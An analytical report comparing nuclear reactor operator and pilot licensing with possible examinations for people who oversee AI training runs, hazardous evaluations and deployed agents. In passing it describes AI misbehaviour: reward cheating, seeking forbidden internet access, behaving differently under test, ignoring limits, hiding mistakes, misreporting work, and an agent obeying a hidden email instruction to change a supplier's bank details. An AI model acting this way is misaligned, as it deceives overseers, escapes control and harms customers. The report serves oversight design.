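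The NRC's *Operator Licensing Programs* (2026) explains how to design an operator exam for a new kind of reactor, the nuclear case most like AI. The reactor company lists the knowledge, skills and abilities the job needs. Experts can rate each task by how frequent, difficult, important and risky it is, and the ratings help decide what to test. A test plan then matches each task to a method. A written test suits knowledge of how a system works, but an examiner has to watch a candidate to judge a skill such as operating equipment. The NRC also expects the company to record what it left out and why.

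The pass mark has to reflect the least a person needs to do the job safely, so the company can't grade on a curve. One accepted way to set the mark is to average experts' estimates of how likely a barely competent person is to answer each question correctly. A company that chooses 80 percent or more doesn't have to justify that mark, because the NRC already accepts 80 percent at existing plants.

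### What a candidate for a reactor license has to do

Candidates must perform the five control manipulations described earlier before the examination. The written examination samples from 14 topics. Some are physics, such as how neutrons multiply and how heat moves through the coolant. Others cover the particular plant, including its core, safety systems and the ways they fail. The rest cover radiation protection, radioactive waste and the plant's normal and emergency procedures. The examination for senior operators draws on seven more topics, including the conditions of the plant's license and how to choose the right procedure in an emergency.

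The operating test draws from a list of 13 items. A candidate may have to do the pre-startup checks, move the reactor between shutdown and power, respond to alarms, run the emergency cooling, and show that they know when to activate the emergency plan. They must also show that they can work as part of a control-room team.

The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* turns these items into a test lasting several days. A new reactor operator has up to six hours for the written examination and needs 80 percent, with no rounding up. The candidate then does 15 short tasks, some of them timed, mostly in the control room or a simulator. Finally, a crew of candidates runs two or three simulator scenarios of 1 to 1.5 hours each. Each scenario starts with a briefing like the one an outgoing shift gives, and candidates should keep a log. A candidate's mistake still counts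 even if a colleague corrects it. Candidates must pass every part.

Some actions in a scenario are critical tasks, such as isolating a ruptured steam generator. According to NRC slides, candidates lose three points for failing one critical task and fail the simulator test if they fail more than one.

The NRC was slow to trust simulators. Before 1987 it didn't consider simulator experience equivalent to running a plant, and that year it required candidates to perform the five manipulations on the real reactor. In 2001, after 14 years of experience with better simulators, it published a rule in the Federal Register that let candidates use a simulator instead. A simulator used for the manipulations must reproduce the reactor's most recent fuel load, and the company must keep testing it and correct any differences from the plant.

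After licensing, operators enter a requalification program that lasts no more than 24 months and then starts again. It includes a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The standard program lists 27 plant events for practice. Operators must practice 12 of them every year, including startup, shutdown and a loss of coolant, and the others every two years.

### What a pilot has to do

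A pilot takes a multiple-choice knowledge test and then a practical test, in which an examiner asks questions and flies with the candidate. The FAA publishes how precisely the candidate must fly. In a steep turn, for example, a candidate for a private certificate must stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude and within 10 knots of the starting speed. A type rating requires another practical test on that type of aircraft, which candidates for an airliner rating usually take in a full-motion simulator. Airline captains return to the simulator for training or a check roughly every 6 to 12 months.

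An examiner can't mark most AI work against a number like 100 feet, but many of the tasks still have a clear right answer.

### Matching the examination to three AI jobs

The three jobs that came closest to the operator's role were watching a training run, directing a hazardous evaluation and supervising agents in use. Much of the NRC's operating test has an equivalent in each.

| Part of the NRC's test | Watching a training run | Directing a hazardous evaluation | Supervising agents in use |
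|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before startup | Restore a saved copy of the model, and check what its tools can reach | Try to reach an outside website from the sandbox, and confirm that the tasks are solvable | Compare the agent's actual access with the approved list |
| Instruments and alarms | Tell a hardware fault from unstable learning, and spot a reward that is rising because of cheating | Tell an attack on the practice target from an attack on a real system | Compare the agent's account of its work with the actual files or payments |
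| Shutdown | Pause the run and cut off the model's tools | Stop every copy and cancel its passwords | Stop the agent without leaving records half changed |
| Emergency plan | Call the security team | Warn any outside organization affected | Tell the customers affected and the developer |
| Teamwork | Hand over unexplained readings to the next shift | Pass on warning signs that colleagues saw earlier | Hand over unfinished tasks and temporary permissions |

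The evaluations column is the easiest to turn into an examination. Its tasks are specific, an examiner could mark them by watching, and evaluators at several organizations failed to do some of them in 2026. For training runs, the parts about tools and security matter most, because handling a loss spike well mainly protects the developer's money.

The examination for people who supervise agents would have to vary with their work, since Sumner's knowledge of Bun might not help him catch an agent misreading a tax form. A regulator could write one common test on permissions, stopping and reporting, and leave the rest to the bodies that already examine accountants or nurses.

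The requirement to perform five control manipulations would also suit AI practitioners. Before taking the examination, a trainee evaluator could set up, watch and stop five tests under a qualified colleague's supervision. Stopping most tests, or agents doing ordinary work, costs little, whereas shutting down a power reactor for practice would lose the company a great deal of electricity. Pausing a large training run is also expensive, so trainees would probably practice on small ones.

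### Theory

Reactor operators study physics because it lets them predict what the plant will do. An operator who adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the cooling water knows that this will reduce the chain reaction and can calculate roughly by how much. Nobody can calculate whether an AI model will look for internet access after being told it has none. Researchers can explain some misbehavior afterward, for example by finding that training rewarded it, but an exam question about why a particular agent cheated would often have no agreed answer.

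An examiner could still ask what to do about the cheating. The written part would also have to rely on related subjects with better-established answers, such as computer networks, access control, statistics and software testing. Reports of past incidents would be another good source of questions. The NRC requires plants to submit them, whereas much of what the public knows about the 2026 break-ins comes from reports that the companies chose to publish.

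Examiners sometimes write flawed theory questions even in nuclear power, where the theory is settled. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) reports that auditors checked 96 questions on fundamentals and found flaws in nine. One question, adapted from a general question bank, asked what a temperature sensor would show in the control room if its circuit broke. The answer was wrong for the candidates' plant, which used a more complex circuit. An AI examination would have the same difficulty. For example, whether pausing an agent also stops the programs it started depends on the software running the agent.

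The NRC gave candidates a separate national examination on fundamentals until 2021. Candidates who had taken it scored 88 percent on the fundamentals questions in their later plant examination, compared with 86 percent for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A separate theory examination may add little for people who have been through a long training program. AI has no such program, so the case for a separate test of the basics is a bit stronger.

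### Simulators

Simulating AI work is easier in one respect than simulating a reactor, because the examiner can run the real software on a sealed-off machine with invented data instead of building a replica control room. But the NRC separates four kinds of realism, and a test of AI work does well on only some of them. It could easily have physical fidelity (the screens look the same) and task fidelity (the candidate does the same things).

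Functional fidelity, meaning the simulator responds as the real system would, is harder. Replaying a recording of an agent gives every candidate the same test, but the recording can't react when a candidate intervenes. A live model can react, but it may act differently with each candidate, and it may not behave as it would at work if it detects the test. A reasonable compromise is to replay a recording until something goes wrong, then have a script or a person play the agent. The NRC does something similar when an instructor plays the technicians and managers outside the simulated control room.

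The fourth kind, psychological fidelity, is the weakest. Candidates know that trouble is coming, whereas someone supervising agents may go for weeks without any. Nuclear examinations have this weakness too, because a scenario puts several failures into about an hour. The operators who slept on duty at Peach Bottom had passed their examinations. An examination can show that someone understands a warning but not that they will be paying attention when it appears. Employers could test attention by adding staged incidents to ordinary shifts, as airport security agencies do when they project images of weapons onto X-ray screens.

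### An operating test for people who supervise agents

In one possible scenario, a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent can read email, change supplier records and make payments up to a limit. The candidate gets a handover note, the list of approved permissions, the agent's trace and the bank's records, and can pause the agent or cancel its access. Each scenario would take about 20 minutes.

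In one scenario, the agent has broader access than the list allows, and the candidate should notice before starting it. In another, the trace shows a payment that doesn't appear in the bank's records. In a third, a supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details, and the agent begins to follow it. The examiner could also disable the pause button, so that the candidate has to cancel the agent's access. Another scenario could start when the agent is halfway through merging two sets of records, so that letting it finish the step is safer than stopping it at once. In another scenario, a payment has gone to the wrong company, and the candidate has to decide whom to tell before all the facts are in. OpenAI took 29 days over a decision of this kind. Some scenarios should contain no problem, because a useful supervisor also lets the agent continue when nothing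 is wrong.

The NRC lets candidates use the plant's procedures during the operating test but expects them to know certain immediate emergency actions from memory. An AI licensing exam could similarly let candidates use whatever AI assistants they have at work, except when deciding whether to stop an agent.

Each scenario needs a standard that a candidate can fail. The NRC gives the example of an instruction to start a pump if the pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, which a candidate could satisfy even by waiting until the pressure reached zero. "Stop the agent if it follows the hidden instruction" has the same fault, and should require the candidate to act before the agent saves the new bank details. When the NRC audited 14 operating tests from 2022 and 2023, it found two critical tasks that candidates could not have failed. It also found time limits with no obvious basis,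 including two whose only recorded justification was that management had agreed to them. An AI examiner who adopted OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm would need to justify that number.

### How many scenarios a test needs

With ten scenarios and a pass mark of eight, luck matters a lot. A candidate who handles 90 percent of such scenarios correctly will pass 93 percent of the time, but one who handles only 70 percent correctly will still pass 38 percent of the time. Thirty scenarios with a pass mark of 25 would distinguish these two candidates much better.

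| Share of scenarios the candidate handles correctly | Chance of passing with 8 of 10 | Chance of passing with 25 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 93 percent | 93 percent |
| 80 percent | 68 percent | 43 percent |
| 70 percent | 38 percent | 8 percent |

Thirty scenarios of 20 minutes would take 10 hours, which is long but not far from what reactor operators go through. The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent. Someone who can't read network logs would probably fail every scenario that depended on them, so 30 similar scenarios would reveal less than expected from the table. The examiner should spread the scenarios across different skills.

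Retakes weaken a short test further. A candidate who handles 70 percent of scenarios and takes the ten-scenario test three times has a 76 percent chance of passing at least once, compared with 21 percent on the longer test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a failed applicant for a reactor operator license must wait two months before applying again, six months after a second failure and two years after each later one, and the applicant's company must describe the extra training each time.

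The quality of the candidates matters as much as the length of the test. If half of the candidates were weak, at the 70 percent level, and half were at the 90 percent level, about 29 percent of those who passed the ten-scenario test would be weak. With 30 scenarios, the share would be about 8 percent. If employers' training had already reduced weak candidates to one in ten, the share would be about 4 percent even with the ten-scenario test.

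Most of the sorting of candidates seems to happen before the NRC's examination, because plants don't send everyone to take it. This helps explain the high pass rates. Between April 2022 and June 2024, 97.1 percent of candidates passed overall and 99.7 percent passed the operating test. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Commendable Effort*, ten candidates from the Vogtle plant in Georgia took the examination in 2011, out of a class of 20 that had started preparing nearly two years earlier. An AI regulator that let anyone apply would need a harder test than the NRC's to be as selective.

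It might also find that hardly anyone could pass. In the laboratory study of coding agents, the most experienced programmers fixed 57 percent of the hidden errors. Someone who handled scenarios at that rate would pass the ten-scenario test only about 12 percent of the time. The participants had no special training, and hidden errors in code are harder to catch than some of the problems above, so real candidates might do much better. If they didn't, the regulator would have to license very few people, lower the standard, or conclude that people can't do the job reliably and require tighter limits on the agents instead.

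### Whether a high score means a safe operator

The best way to check whether an examination predicts performance would be to test a group of applicants, hire all of them regardless of score, and compare their scores with how well they do the job. The NRC rules this out because it would put people who are likely to fail in charge of a reactor. The alternative is to compare the scores and performance of people already in the job. Because those people have all been through selection, their scores are bunched together, which usually makes the test look less useful than it is. Even a good test rarely correlates above 0.5 with an important measure of performance, and correlations above 0.3 are uncommon in practice.

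The NRC mainly requires content validity, meaning evidence that the examination covers what the job involves. Experts who know the work have to judge this. AI has few such experts, and many of them work for the companies that a regulator would be examining.

An examination's usefulness would be easier to check in AI than in nuclear power. Evaluators can stage harmless incidents during supervisors' normal work and count how many each supervisor catches. With enough supervisors, a regulator could check within a year whether those with high examination scores caught more. Nobody can do this with a running reactor, and nuclear plants have too few new operators for reliable statistics. If scores did not predict performance, that would be a good reason to drop the examination.

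### The certificates on offer in 2026

Several organizations already sell AI credentials, which fall into two broad groups, governance and security. No government appears to require one for any of the three jobs.

The governance certificates mostly use multiple-choice questions. The International Association of Privacy Professionals issues the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate for people who help organizations follow AI laws and policies. Candidates answer 100 multiple-choice questions in under three hours, and holders keep the certificate through continuing education, without another examination. ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, offers the Advanced in AI Audit certificate to people who already hold an auditing qualification. Its examination has 90 multiple-choice questions. Training companies also certify auditors in ISO/IEC 42001, an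 international standard for how organizations manage AI, typically after a course of about five days.

These certificates resemble the administrative part of the senior operator's examination, which covers license conditions and the procedures for approving changes. That knowledge is useful to a manager or an auditor, but a candidate could earn any of these certificates without ever stopping an agent.

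Security certificates are more practical. The OSCP, a general certificate from the training company OffSec, gives candidates almost 24 hours to break into a set of computers and another 24 to write a report. Some AI security courses have adopted this format. Practical DevSecOps, for example, requires candidates for its Certified AI Security Professional certificate to complete hands-on challenges and write a report. CompTIA's SecAI+ examination combines multiple-choice questions with simulated tasks.

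These tests are closer to the NRC's, but they mostly measure whether a candidate can attack or defend a system, which is a different skill from running a dangerous test safely. An excellent red-teamer could still forget to check a sandbox's network connections. A license for test directors would need its own operating test, in which the candidate has to find a gap in a sandbox.

Issuers usually base their questions on a survey or panel of practitioners. This is evidence of content validity, which the NRC also relies on. No issuer appears to have published a study showing that certificate holders do the work better than people without one. The NRC hasn't shown this for reactor operators either, but it does publish its pass rates and its examiners' mistakes. A private issuer earns money from candidates and has less reason to publish this information. A regulator that wanted to use one of these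 certificates could require the issuer to publish it and insist on approving the questions in advance, as the NRC does.

### How often to retest

Reactor operators can go 24 months between written examinations because the plant changes slowly. If a company replaced its model every four months, a practitioner tested on the same schedule would work with six models between written examinations and three between annual operating tests. Preparing a new examination for each model also looks impractical. The NRC suggests 18 months' notice before the first examination of operators at a new kind of plant, which is longer than many AI models stay in use.

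The NRC's guidance on self-reliant plants suggests a better rule. Those plants may go longer than 24 months between requalification examinations if they can justify it, and the NRC considers, among other things, whether the plant's design or operation has changed significantly. An AI regulator could apply the same reasoning to test more often, with a general examination every two years or so and a short check whenever the system changes significantly.

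A pilot who moves to a new version of an aircraft they are qualified on often takes only a short course on the differences. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how that can go wrong. Before the MAX's two crashes, pilots of earlier 737s could qualify on it with a brief computer course and no simulator time. The course didn't mention the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. Boeing had wanted to avoid simulator training because it would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. The FAA required simulator training before the MAX flew passengers again in the United States. An AI company would have a similar reason to call every new model a small update, so it shouldn't be the only one to decide which updates are small.

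Before switching models, the company could run the new one through a fixed set of scenarios, including some where a person tells it to stop, to help decide how much preparation supervisors need. If it behaved much as the old one did, a written notice might be enough. If it ignored a limit that the old model followed, or hid its mistakes in a new way, supervisors would have to practice on it first. The scenarios might not bring out every new behavior, so supervisors should probably also begin with fewer agents and tighter permissions after each change.

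The other two jobs need different rules. A test director always works with unfamiliar models, so the director's requalification should cover the sandboxes, the monitoring tools and the lessons of recent incidents, which carry over from one test to the next. The software for training runs may change every day, too often for engineers to sit an examination after each update. A briefing at the start of each shift could keep them up to date instead.

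Frequent examinations also have drawbacks, as the NRC found when its 1987 requalification examination drove experienced operators away. Short practical checks that employers run and regulators inspect are therefore more promising than a national examination every few months.

The NRC's rule about time on shift would transfer to AI almost unchanged. Reactor operators who have been away from the job too long must work supervised hours that include a full tour of the plant and every step of the shift handover. A person who supervises AI agents probably needs those hours more than a reactor operator does, because after three months away they may come back to a different model with different permissions.
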